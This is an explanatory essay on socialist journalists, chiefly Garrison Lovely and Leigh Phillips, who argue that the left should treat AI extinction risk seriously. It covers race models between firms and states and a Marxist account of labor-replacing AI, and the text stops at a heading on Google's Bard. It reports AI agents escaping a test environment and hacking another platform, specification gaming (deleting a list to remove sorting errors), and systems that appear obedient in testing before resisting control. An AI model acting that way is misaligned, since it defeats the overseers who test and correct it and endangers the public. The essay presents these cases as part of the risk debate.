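# Socialist writers who argue that the left should take AI extinction risk seriously

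## Who these writers are and what they claim

Since 2023, a small number of socialist journalists have argued that advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone or permanently end human control over the future, and that the left should take this danger seriously. They see it as another argument against capitalism, because private companies are racing to build the technology for profit.

People who worry about extinction from AI have tended to come from philosophy and the technology industry, and few of them write as anti-capitalists. Left-wing writing on AI deals mostly with discrimination, surveillance and jobs, and much of it dismisses talk of extinction as advertising for AI companies. The most visible writers to combine socialism with concern about extinction are Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist in Brooklyn, and Leigh Phillips, who writes on science and politics. Both made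 their case in *Jacobin*, the American socialist magazine.

### The extinction argument in outline

Existential risk, or x-risk, is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Loss of control counts even if everyone survives. In *What Harms Will AI Cause, and What Can We Do About Them?*, a Current Affairs interview with the left magazine's editor, Nathan Robinson, Lovely describes the best future some AI developers hope for, a world of limitless abundance taken from Iain Banks's science fiction. Lovely says humans in that world are not in charge and live "sort of like pets".

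The leading AI laboratories say they are working toward artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (Lovely, 2024) uses the common definition of AGI as a system at least as good as humans at almost any intellectual task. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it as a system that outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work". That definition is based on paid labor, which is one reason a socialist might take an interest. Superintelligence, the stage beyond AGI, would be far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field.

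Alignment, the task of making a system pursue the aims its makers or users intend, is hard because of how developers make these systems. In deep learning, the method behind ChatGPT and its rivals, they feed huge amounts of data to a many-layered network, which adjusts itself until its outputs fit the data. Nobody writes the resulting behavior down in advance. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, told Lovely that the work was more like "poking something in a Petri dish" than writing code.

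The standard argument that AI could cause extinction, as Lovely presents it, begins with developers building a system that matches human scientists at research and development. Copying it would cost little, and each copy would earn far more than the cost of its electricity, so its owners could run an enormous number at once. Lovely pictures a digital workforce of billions. Some of these workers would improve the design of AI, the improved versions would improve it further, and the process could continue until it produced superintelligence. AI researchers call this an intelligence explosion. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two founders of deep learning who shared the 2018 Turing Award (computing's highest prize), wrote with others in October 2023 that they saw "no fundamental reason" for progress to stop at the human level.

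A powerful system would do no harm if its goals matched people's. But developers train a system toward some target, and systems can hit targets in ways nobody intended. Lovely gives the example of a program that was meant to eliminate the sorting errors in a list and deleted the list. On a larger scale, the same fault could be lethal without any malice. Lovely borrows Stephen Hawking's comparison with an engineer who has nothing against ants but drowns an anthill when he floods a valley for a hydroelectric project. Bengio similarly points out that humans have driven hundreds of species extinct, largely by accident.

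Lovely thinks ownership could make a dangerous AI hard to switch off, since one powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably also be the most valuable thing in existence. He thinks people might find it easier to unplug the New York Stock Exchange. Some of those who worry about AI add that no single system would need to be superintelligent, because enough copies of a human-level one might pose the same threat. People could also cause a disaster by misusing an AI that has no harmful goals of its own. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, told a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that AI tools could already fill in some of the missing steps in making a bioweapon, though incompletely.

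Lovely acknowledges that every link in this chain is conditional. Developers may run out of good data, politics may disrupt the supply of chips, and larger systems may stop performing better. Several skeptics, among them the complexity researcher Melanie Mitchell and Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told him in 2023 that they had seen no convincing evidence of AI systems becoming more autonomous. In September 2026, Phillips (2026) began *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* with a swarm of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, programs that act on their own over many steps, which had broken out of a test environment and hacked another company's platform. The incident makes the skeptics' remark look outdated, although an escape from a test is far from an intelligence explosion.

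Lovely argues that the stakes make extinction risk worth taking seriously, without claiming that extinction is likely. He calls the risk "inherently speculative" and says that the idea of losing control to machines is still far from a scientific consensus. He writes that averaging the handful of expert surveys might give a chance of at least a few percent, and the philosopher David Chalmers told him that even a 5 percent chance of human-level AI would be something to worry about. This argument won't persuade readers who put the probability at effectively zero, but those who think it is merely low have to say how low and why.

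### Lovely's map of the debate

Lovely sorts the public argument into three camps in the 2024 article and again in *What do socialism and effective altruism have in common?*, a June 2024 interview with Spencer Greenberg on the Clearer Thinking podcast.

People in the field of AI safety, whom opponents call doomers, think that AI could kill everyone or permanently disempower humanity. Hinton and Bengio are now the most eminent of them. The best-known popularizer of these views is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who has argued for an international moratorium on large new training runs.

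The critics work in AI ethics, and Lovely's examples include the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Timnit Gebru. They study harms AI already causes, such as discriminatory software and worker surveillance, and they fear that institutions will give too much responsibility to systems that are biased and often wrong. Many think that talk of extinction makes the companies' products seem more impressive and distracts from those harms.

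The accelerationists, whom Lovely usually calls boosters, want AI sooner. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen believes that AI will bring abundance and that any slowdown will lead to deaths. A few go further and would not mind if machines replaced humans. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), said in 2023 that "we should not resist succession". Lovely's cover story opens with Sutton and the Google cofounder Larry Page, who has reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent AI-driven extinction as "sentimental nonsense".

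The worriers agree with accelerationists that AGI is possible and would change everything, and with critics that the companies need restraining, though they and the critics disagree about how capable the machines are. The overlap with accelerationists helps to explain why left-wing readers distrust the worriers, some of whose ideas did help to start the race. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has credited Yudkowsky with doing "more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", partly because of his role in the decision to found OpenAI. Lovely is not alone in describing hostility between the AI safety and AI ethics communities. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2024) writes that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had taken the two terms for near synonyms until he learned that the communities "despise each other".

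In 2024 Lovely responded by redrawing the line to separate companies from civil society. On one side he saw trillion-dollar companies that want AI to be more powerful and profitable, and on the other civil society groups, both safety and ethics, that want it to reflect values that often clash with profit. He contrasted the $144 million that, on one estimate, went to AI safety start-ups and nonprofits in 2022 with the more than $600 billion of corporate investment in AI between 2020 and 2022. He could point Greenberg to real common ground, since people in both the safety and ethics camps support legal protection for whistleblowers and liability for harm. But he also conceded that some ethics people see the licensing of large models, a favorite proposal of the safety camp, as a way to lock in the dominance of the biggest firms, and that the camps disagree over whether developers should release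 powerful models for anyone to download.

By 2026 Lovely had named a fourth position, the AI reformer, and placed himself in it. In *Obsolete*, his book of that year, reformers agree with the worriers that AI is powerful and could become catastrophic, and with the critics that the problem is who controls it. He argues that a chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicide and a superintelligence that escapes human control would both come from unaccountable organizations racing to release systems they do not understand. The campaign page AI Reform summarizes the position, calling governance "the essential lever" and offering no purely technical solution.

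Lovely disagrees with both the critics who call language models elaborate autocomplete and the AI safety camp. He insists that deep learning works astonishingly well and could do great good in science, which the critics dispute, but he also argues that even perfect alignment would not be enough. His book announcement, *“Sam Altman Would Hate It.” My Book Obsolete is Available for Preorder*, describes an "Alignment Polycrisis" with four layers. Developers must get machines to do what people want (the technical layer), and people must want the right things (the normative layer). Competitors will pay for only as much alignment as helps them compete, and rival states will use fear of each other as a reason to hurry. On this view, even if developers solved the technical layer, the owners of an obedient machine could still use it to make everyone else redundant.

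### The main texts, 2022 to 2026

Lovely first brought these themes to *Jacobin* in September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT. *The Socialist Case for Longtermism* concerns the value of future people and does not depend on any claim about AI. Longtermism is the view that the far future matters greatly, and most readers who knew of it knew it as the philosophy of billionaire donors. Lovely argued that socialists already believed it, because they accept that future people count whenever they talk about climate change. If humans last as long as a typical mammal species, they have about 700,000 years left, so most people are not yet born. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a bottle broken in the woods that cuts a girl a hundred years later, where the delay does not excuse the person who broke it. This concern for future people became the moral premise of his later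 work on AI. His 2024 article calls extinction "categorically worse" than a catastrophe that some people survive, because extinction eliminates the entire human future.

The argument over AI extinction risk spread from specialists to the news in May 2023, when Hinton resigned from a senior post at Google to speak more freely about the chance that AI could wipe out humanity. In the same month the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed first, followed by Altman and the heads of other top laboratories. Anyone on the left who repeated the warning after that had to explain why they agreed with the people running the AI industry.

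"Can Humanity Survive AI?" appeared in January 2024 as the cover story of *Jacobin*'s winter issue on AI. Lovely says in *My Cover Story in Jacobin* that he worked on it for five months and drew on conversations with three dozen people. The article presents the extinction argument and reports the quarrel between the camps. It contends that competition for profit leads companies to cut corners on safety and push the risk onto everyone else, and it ends by calling the contest "capitalism versus humanity". Lovely criticizes the left for being "conspicuously quiet" about the worst scenario and says that socialists who won't engage with what future systems might do are "ceding their seat at the table". He argues that if a few technologists are the only people who admit that AI is improving fast, politicians will listen to them. He adds that even readers who find extinction far-fetched should care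 who decides what values a powerful AI will have.

Jacobin published this argument without adopting it as the magazine's line. Its 2025 article *Don’t Believe the Hype — or Doom — About AI* treats AI hype as a structural part of the American economy and a way for capital to try to determine everyone's future, and it treats AI doom the same way.

*Obsolete: The AI Industry's Trillion-Dollar Race to Replace You—and How to Stop It* followed in 2026, published jointly by OR Books and *The Nation*. Lovely announced a wide release on June 23, but the bookseller ThriftBooks listed it for September 15. The emphasis has shifted since the cover story. Lovely now focuses on what he calls the "Obsoleting Project", an attempt by "a tiny group of people", backed by the world's richest organizations, to build a machine that produces labor itself. Owners have always used capital to replace some labor, he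 argues, as when tractors replaced scythes, but they still needed humans, which limited what they could do. A machine that removed that limit would be an "inequality engine", turning vast capital into other people's unemployment. The book still includes extinction as a possible outcome, but a reader can now reject that possibility and still have a reason to oppose the project. This is a sensible change for an author who says he is trying to reach "skeptics and lefties".

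Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), a review of the book, observes that Lovely approaches the subject from above, as a problem of political economy, while other recent authors have started with workers on the ground. The reviewer also repeats his point that AI has disrupted the usual political alliances, putting Elon Musk on the side of the Service Employees International Union against Nancy Pelosi and Andreessen.

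Phillips's "AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk." came out in *Jacobin* in September 2026, after the OpenAI agents escaped and while the left was arguing about whether to believe the alarm. Phillips grants skeptics that Silicon Valley oversold cryptocurrency and the metaverse, and that earlier predictions of doom were wrong about overpopulation, the Y2K computer bug and black holes from the Large Hadron Collider. He answers that the fable of the boy who cried wolf does not teach that there are no wolves. He says that suspecting that some warnings serve the industry is no substitute for examining the evidence, and that many of those who ask for precautions are independent academics, regulators and whistleblowers.

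Phillips's conclusion is weaker than Lovely's and easier to defend. He says that nobody has to find human extinction "especially plausible" to conclude that advanced AI poses far greater dangers than the skeptics allow. He cites Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned about risks to the banking system. The article gives the extinction scenario less support than a quick reading might suggest.

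### The writers and their ties

The writers covered here write as socialists, or in left outlets from a socialist standpoint, and accept that AI poses a risk of humanity-wide catastrophe. Lovely and Phillips meet both criteria. Senator Bernie Sanders, who announced plans with Representative Greg Casar in September 2026 for a bill to ban superintelligent AI, is an ally, but his role is as a legislator. Robinson of *Current Affairs* is a borderline case. In his interview with Lovely, he worried about killer robots and about amateurs creating a pandemic in a garage, but in September 2026 he was still asking how AI would kill literally everyone.

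Lovely wrote about other subjects before AI. His early articles for Jacobin cover a freezing Brooklyn jail, solitary confinement and a district attorney's race in Queens, and include interviews with the musicians Michael Stipe and Conor Oberst. Before that he worked for the consulting firm McKinsey, which he wrote about as a whistleblower in *The Nation*. One of his clients was ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency. The job began as a reorganization of its personnel department, but became a drive to hire deportation officers once Donald Trump took office. A senior partner had explained that McKinsey did "execution" and left policy to others. Lovely told Clearer Thinking that he asked at a team meeting what would have stopped the firm from helping the Nazis buy barbed wire. His later writing on AI companies seems to echo this experience, describing well-meaning people in institutions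 where incentives determine the decisions.

His socialism is cautious. He favors worker cooperatives, seats for workers on company boards, and taking services such as health care out of the market where the market provides them badly, and he distrusts attempts to change everything at once. He had been curious about AI since college but held back from writing about it after ChatGPT appeared because he had no technical training. He told Robinson he changed his mind because much of the journalism on AI either rehashed press releases or dismissed the technology out of hand.

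Phillips came to the subject as an enthusiast for industry and technology who had mocked prophets of collapse. *Austerity Ecology & the Collapse-Porn Addicts* (2015) is a socialist attack on green writers who call for limits to growth, and *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019), written with Michal Rozworski, argues that the internal planning of giant firms shows that economic planning can work. His background makes him an unlikely person to take AI extinction risk seriously, which may be why he spends so long on false alarms.

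Lovely has ties to effective altruism, the movement to which critics often trace the idea of AI extinction. Effective altruists try to do the most good by calculation, and many of them have come to regard AI as the most pressing problem. Lovely says he turned to the left and to effective altruism at about the same time and saw both as radically egalitarian. He disclosed the connection in the body of his 2024 article. After discovering the movement in 2017, he began giving 10 to 20 percent of his income to global health charities and groups that oppose factory farming, organized a local chapter as a volunteer, and worked for a related anti-poverty nonprofit. He also once received a grant from EA Funds, which gets money from Open Philanthropy, the foundation of the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy is the leading funder of AI safety organizations, including many that appear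 in the article, and it gave OpenAI $30 million.

A skeptic can fairly say that Lovely learned the extinction argument among people who already believed it, and that several of his sources share a funder. But the grant paid for work at a nonprofit newsroom that covers New York politics, and Lovely says he was somewhat wary of effective altruism's AI wing because there was already so much avoidable suffering to deal with. He also told Greenberg that effective altruists ask how to improve the world as it stands, but seldom ask why some people have so much money and power in the first place.

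He remains connected to effective altruism. In 2026 he posted *Help me launch Obsolete* on the Effective Altruism Forum, asking readers to preorder the book and introduce him to podcast hosts and members of Congress. He warned them that the book was not "orthodox AI safety translated for a lay audience" and invited them to criticize it in public.

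## The argument that profit and competition make catastrophe more likely

The extinction argument requires only a powerful system with the wrong goals, and does not depend on any claim about companies. Socialist writers add an explanation of why people would rush to build such a system before they knew how to control it. This explanation has five steps, and a reader can accept some and reject others.

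1. Developers keep the gains from AI while everyone bears the risk. Lovely writes that companies chasing profit will go on "externalizing risks the rest of us never agreed to bear". An externality is a cost of someone's activity that falls on people who did not agree to it, such as sickness downstream of a factory that dumps waste in a river. Nobody has to be a socialist to accept this. The experts behind the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review with the backing of more than 30 states and international organizations, call it a "typical market failure" when a product costs society more than it costs the developer. They add that companies have less reason to spend on safety when a harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Extinction is the extreme case, because nobody would be left to sue.

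2. A careful firm loses ground to a careless one. The same experts warn that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a rival that doesn't. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has said that under such intense competition intentions don't particularly matter. OpenAI saw the problem coming. In its charter, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes, it worried about a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". When Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down in September 2026, the socialist article Links' *The silent bomb* took his appeal as an admission that no company can stop by itself. Amodei has an interest in that claim, since it excuses Anthropic for carrying on, but it could still be true.

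3. Investors turn labs with a mission into ordinary companies. Lovely points out that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all began as independent organizations with altruistic aims. By the end of 2023 Google owned DeepMind, Microsoft had bought 49 percent of OpenAI's for-profit arm for $13 billion, and Anthropic had taken up to $6 billion from Google and Amazon. A developer at a leading lab told him that the labs' leaders expect AI to make money unnecessary and seek profit mainly to raise funds, but that the investors then press for more of it. That is one anonymous person's view of other people's motives, and it needs support from what the companies have actually done.

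4. Owners want a worker that needs no human, so they pay for autonomy. An assistant that stops to ask permission still needs a person beside it. In November 2023 Altman told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI would make its agents "more and more powerful" and that the business value of doing so would be "pretty good". Autonomy also makes a misaligned system more dangerous, because a system that waits for approval before each action gives people a chance to refuse.

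5. Systems that companies train to make money will keep that aim as they gain power. Markus Anderljung, policy chief at the AI safety think tank GovAI, told Lovely that anyone who worries about capitalism now should worry more about an economy run by AI systems "explicitly trained to maximize profit". This is the most speculative step. Companies now train their models mostly to predict text, complete tasks and please the people who rate the answers, so profit affects the training only indirectly.

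### Two firms

Two firms might still hurry even if both understood the danger. Suppose, for illustration, that they compete for a market worth $100 billion to whichever one leads it, and each must choose between caution and speed. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, worth $50 billion on average. If only one hurries, it has a 90 percent chance and its rival has 10 percent.

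Each firm that hurries also adds one percentage point to the probability of a catastrophe that would cost the world $10 trillion, so its haste costs the world an expected $100 billion. But each firm bears only 1 percent of any such loss, through its own shareholders and staff, so one firm's haste costs each firm an expected $1 billion. The first row of the table gives the results for one firm, and the other two rows apply to states.

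| Expected payoff to one player, in billions of dollars | Both cautious | It alone hurries | Its rival alone hurries | Both hurry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm that bears 1% of the loss | 50 | 89 | 9 | 48 |
| State that bears 20% of the loss | 50 | 70 | −10 | 10 |
| State that bears 20%, with a higher risk and a fear of falling behind | 50 | 40 | −90 | −50 |

If its rival holds back, a firm gets $89 billion by hurrying and $50 billion by holding back. If its rival hurries, it gets $48 billion by hurrying and $9 billion by holding back. Hurrying earns $39 billion more either way, so both firms hurry and get $48 billion each, though they would have got $50 billion each if both had held back. The world's expected loss is then $200 billion, twice the value of the whole market, and people outside the two firms bear $196 billion of it.

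Both firms judge the danger correctly. Speed is worth $40 billion to each, and a catastrophe would cost each $100 billion, so a firm would hurry unless hurrying added at least 40 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. They also have little reason to agree to be cautious, since mutual caution would gain each only $2 billion.

Executives would die in an extinction too, which should make them care about the risk but may not make them slow down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 paper, models the race to AGI with a catastrophe that hits every player equally, whoever causes it. The same loss counts against deploying first and against waiting, so it cancels out when a player decides when to move, and a larger catastrophe slows nobody down. In the two-firm example, each firm's haste adds a separate danger, so a firm that bore more than 40 percent of the loss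 would hold back. Which model is more realistic depends on whether one cautious developer reduces the danger or just leaves someone else to cause it.

### Two rival states

Suppose the two competitors are governments instead of firms, and each counts 20 percent of the world's loss as its own because it answers for a whole population. Each government's own haste then costs it $20 billion. Speed is still worth $40 billion, so both hurry, and each one's payoff falls from $50 billion to $10 billion. This is much worse than the result for the firms, so the governments have a much stronger reason to agree to stop. They also need less evidence of danger to stop on their own, because a government gives up speed once its haste adds more than 2 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, compared with 40 for a firm.

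Both of these cases are prisoner's dilemmas. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines a prisoner's dilemma as a situation in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. People who say "if we don't build it, China will" are usually describing this situation.

But governments fear each other in a way that firms don't. Suppose each racing state adds 2.5 points to the risk, and a state that holds back while its rival races loses a further $50 billion in security. If its rival holds back, a state gains $50 billion by holding back too, but only $40 billion by racing. If its rival races, it loses $50 billion by racing too, but $90 billion by holding back. Each state therefore does best by copying the other. Without the security loss, holding back would always be better.

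Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call this a trust dilemma and think it describes a race to superintelligence between the United States and China. They start from the usual case for racing, which assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. A technology that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it, if that state lost control of it. Rivals would have reason to attack the data centers before the project was finished. So rational governments would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected the other side to. Katzke and Futerman take the military advantage and well-informed, rational governments as given to show that the case for racing fails on its own terms. Their argument doesn't cover a government that doubts the danger or thinks it can win without serious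 losses.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, find that whether countries race depends on what their governments believe. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk. If the perceived advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk, the countries are likely to accelerate. If the perceived risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that adding existential risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

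So evidence of danger should matter more to a government than to a firm that bears a hundredth of the loss. This only partly supports the socialists, because states bring their own dangers. Unlike firms, states might bomb each other's data centers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race between states also encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder and hinders American and Chinese cooperation on safety research.

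### What the race models find

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model, still used by researchers, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c − s* wins, so taking precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

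A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε/μ*. Beating a rival is worth *e*, but only if the winning AI works, so the expected gain is *εse/μ*. The cost comes from the cases in which the team would have won anyway. With *n* teams that happens 1/*n* of the time, and the team now runs an extra risk of *ε*, so the cost is *ε/n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

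*s = μ/(en)*, and a probability of disaster of *1 − μ/(en)*,

as long as *μ* is smaller than *en*. If *μ* is larger, every team takes full precautions.

With two teams, *μ* = 1 and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. Halving the enmity between two teams (*e* = 0.5) reduces it to zero. With two teams and full enmity, the chance rises from 50 to about 67 percent if each team learns its own capability, and stays there if all teams learn each other's. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind puts less effort into safety to stay ahead.

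*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) recasts the race as one between firms. Its formula gives each of two firms an expected payoff of 0.25 when they race under full enmity with no information, and 0.5 when both take full precautions.

This model supports the claim about competition, but nothing in it is specific to capitalism. The teams cut corners even though a disaster would wipe out everything they could have won, so their risk-taking doesn't depend on shifting the harm to outsiders. Profit could enter through *e*, the level of enmity. If Lovely is right that AI will be a winner-takes-all market, a firm that comes second gets little, so its enmity is close to 1 even if its managers like their competitors. But two hostile governments would also have an *e* close to 1.

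In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) tries to measure how much of the danger comes from the race between labs and how much from each lab bearing only part of the hazard it creates. Gan models three labs that split their computing power between customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a slower lab reaches each level of capability knowing more about how to control it. In the main scenario, the racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe on the way. Under a common limit on research, they take 69 months and the chance is 4.1 percent.

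Gan then removes the two causes one at a time. Removing the contest for commercial leadership first closes more than 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk. The order matters, and averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap. That average falls to 44 percent if the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75. Gan also finds that one lab holding back alone achieves much less than a rule for all labs, because its rivals slow down only partly.

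These figures are less solid than they look. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan says they are not estimates of the real risk. Gan also assumes how hard the labs race and then sets the strength of the contest to account for whatever the other motives can't explain, so the contest's large role is partly a product of the method. The calculation counts only losses to the labs' own stakes, so what Gan calls the hazard externality is harm that labs do to each other. Lovely mostly objects to harm to the public, which Gan leaves out of both the race and the common limit. Counting the public's losses would favor an even slower pace, though counting what customers gain from earlier AI would favor a faster one.

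There is some experimental evidence as well as mathematical models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants competing against an opponent chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. They responded to the opponent's previous move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. The researchers conclude that risk tolerance alone doesn't explain the choices. Company boards may behave differently from players in a simplified game, but the result suggests that labs that are behind need watching at least as closely as the leaders.

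### A machine that produces labor

The race makes companies hurry, and Lovely argues that they are hurrying to build a machine that produces labor. He describes this machine in *Obsolete* and calls it the Obsoleting Machine. According to the Jacobin review, he wants readers to think of AGI as a new type of machine instead of a new type of brain.

A factory owner who wants to expand today has to hire people, who can ask for more money, quit or strike. An owner with AGI could buy chips and electricity instead. According to this argument, OpenAI's definition of AGI is a plain statement of the company's goal.

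Lovely uses Marx to show that the goal is old. He quotes *Capital*: "The machine is a means for producing surplus-value." Surplus value is the value that workers produce beyond what their wages cost. Marx argued that machines lower the cost of the goods workers live on, so a worker covers his own wages in less of the day and spends more of it working for the owner. Lovely also cites *The Communist Manifesto*, which says that machinery turns the worker into "an appendage of the machine". Managers since Frederick Taylor, the American who pioneered timing workers' movements, have tried to make people behave more like machines, and AGI would complete that effort by replacing the people altogether.

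Marx supports this argument less clearly than the quotations suggest. He held that machines pass on their own value to the product and that only living labor creates new value. A fully automated economy would then produce no surplus value, so capitalists would seem to have little reason to aim for one. Lovely's argument needs only Marx's account of why each owner buys machines, which still holds because each firm gains by cutting its own wage bill, whatever happens to profits overall.

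Ajeya Cotra, a risk researcher at Open Philanthropy, links this argument to extinction. She told Lovely that a maximally efficient market economy would logically end up without humans, because humans are "just very inefficient creatures for making money". If people enjoy the result, she wrote, it will be because they started out with the power and used it to shape the system around human values. Today even a ruthless owner needs healthy, reasonably cooperative workers and paying customers. If the economy ran without people, its owners, or the machines themselves, would not have that reason to look after people.

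Lovely's argument has a gap, because his dream worker for capitalists is a "compliant" AGI. Nobody wants to buy a worker who ignores instructions, so the profit motive also gives companies a reason to work on control. A company will fix a model that insults customers, because otherwise it loses them. It has much less reason to look for a fault that appears only when systems are powerful enough to resist correction, especially if the search takes a year and a rival is six months behind. The labor argument is therefore strongest as an account of unemployment and lost bargaining power. To explain a risk of extinction, it also needs the claim that a system can seem obedient throughout testing and stop obeying later.

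### Capitalism and AI as misaligned optimizers

A misaligned optimizer is anything that pursues a narrow target at the expense of what people value. Lovely reports that the AI Objectives Institute, a research lab founded by the former radio host Brittney Gallagher and the privacy researcher Peter Eckersley, applies the term to both capitalism and AI. A company pursues profit, and an AI system in training pursues a reward signal. Both targets stand in for something people want, and the trouble comes from what they leave out. Lovely lists monopolies, pyramid-style marketing schemes and poisoned air and rivers as results of pursuing profit alone. Many of his sources compared corporations to superintelligences, because a corporation can do things that none of its members could do alone.

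The comparison makes the extinction argument easier for a left-wing reader to believe. Such a reader already accepts that an organization can do enormous damage without anyone in it wanting to, that more power makes the damage worse, and that the damage may continue even when people in the organization understand it. Lovely writes that ExxonMobil's scientists had established by 1977 that its product was warming the planet, and that the company lied to the public while it built its oil platforms higher to allow for rising seas.

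The comparison fails at several points. Capitalism has no single goal and nobody in charge. It consists of many firms working against each other, and much of the harm comes from their failure to coordinate, as in the two-firm example. Deger Turan, the institute's president, seems to mean this when he defines existential risk as a "failure to coordinate in the face of a risk". A misaligned superintelligence would be the opposite problem, a single agent that coordinates too well. An individual corporation resembles such an agent more closely than capitalism as a whole does.

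Corporations are also made of people. Employees leak documents and refuse orders, customers leave, courts impose fines, and companies take time to act. Those limits have kept companies from doing worse, and an AI system might have none of them. So humanity's having survived corporations is weak evidence that it would survive a superintelligence.

The comparison also can't show that AI systems will behave like profit-seekers. Even someone who accepts the whole case against corporations needs separate evidence about how AI systems behave. Lovely writes that superhuman agents "ruthlessly optimize for a reward", which assumes what skeptics deny. Current language models mostly follow instructions and don't seem to pursue much ruthlessly, and a company that expected a ruthless agent to turn on it would have no reason to build one.

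### Would the danger exist without profit?

The Soviet Union had no private shareholders, but its government still built nuclear and biological weapons. Anthrax escaped from a military laboratory at Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed dozens of people, and the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986. In China, the other leading AI power, the state sets many of the industry's priorities. Socialist writers know this, and Links blames competition between major powers as well as between corporations, though it traces the core of the problem to ownership.

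Recklessness alone could also be enough. Lovely describes the unilateralist's curse, an idea popular among people who worry about AI, in which one member of a group can cause harm to everyone. If many scientists know how to make a disease deadlier, only one of them has to publish the method to put everyone at risk. Many people came to believe that AI could wipe out humanity, he writes, but only the most ambitious and risk-tolerant of them started companies to build it. The same kind of people would come forward if the goal were prestige or military power instead of profit. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

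Even a careful public agency might get alignment wrong, because nobody knows how to do it reliably. In Gan's scenario, labs that follow a common rule for 69 months still run a 4 percent risk.

These points refute the claim that profit is a necessary cause of the danger, and they show that Lovely's slogan of "capitalism versus humanity" is too simple. They don't show that profit is harmless. Private companies are doing most of the racing now, and in the worked example a firm tolerates twenty times as much added risk as a state does. A government that makes millions of workers redundant also has to think about unrest, whereas a company can treat their redundancy as the source of its profit.

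Competition for profit also leaves developers less time to catch their mistakes. This reply depends on safety research making progress, though. In Gan's model, slowing down can add danger if safety knowledge doesn't grow, because people spend more months living with risky systems. So someone who thinks alignment is either hopeless or easy has much less reason to care whether competition speeds up development.

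### Is capitalism already the existential risk?

Other left-wing critics agree that capitalism is dangerous but don't think anyone needs AI to prove it. Companies that must grow to survive are already wrecking the climate and the soil, so there is no need to estimate the probability of harm. Wealthy technologists who sign letters about extinction have shown much less urgency about emissions or pandemics. These critics see AI as one more product of a system that will destroy human life if nobody stops it, and they think restraining AI alone would achieve very little.

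The objection is right that climate damage is certain and AI extinction is a guess. Readers who care mainly about harm to people now alive, and who think the chance of AI extinction is tiny, should put climate change first. But the objection gives no reason to think the chance is tiny. If companies will knowingly heat the planet for money, that is a reason to expect them to take other risks with people's lives, including this one.

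Lovely notes that scientists first suggested in the late nineteenth century that burning carbon could warm the climate, and that they took nearly a hundred years to reach a consensus. He doubts that people will have decades to reach one on AI. Anyone who wants to deal with AI by first abolishing capitalism has to do it before the labs succeed, and the Soviet record suggests that abolishing capitalism would not be enough.

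Lovely's labor argument is the best reason for socialists to treat AI as more than one issue among many. Workers have won most of their concessions from capital because capital needed their labor. If owners could replace workers with machines, a general strike would not stop production, and the left would lose its main way to force action on the climate or anything else.

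## What the companies' conduct shows

If competition for profit makes AI companies careless, their record should show it. Lovely's 2024 cover story cites episodes at Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and he later added the fight over a California safety bill. Most of these happened roughly as he describes, but it is harder to say whether profit was the cause, because governments and charities also overrule their experts and resist outside control.

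### Google's release of Bard

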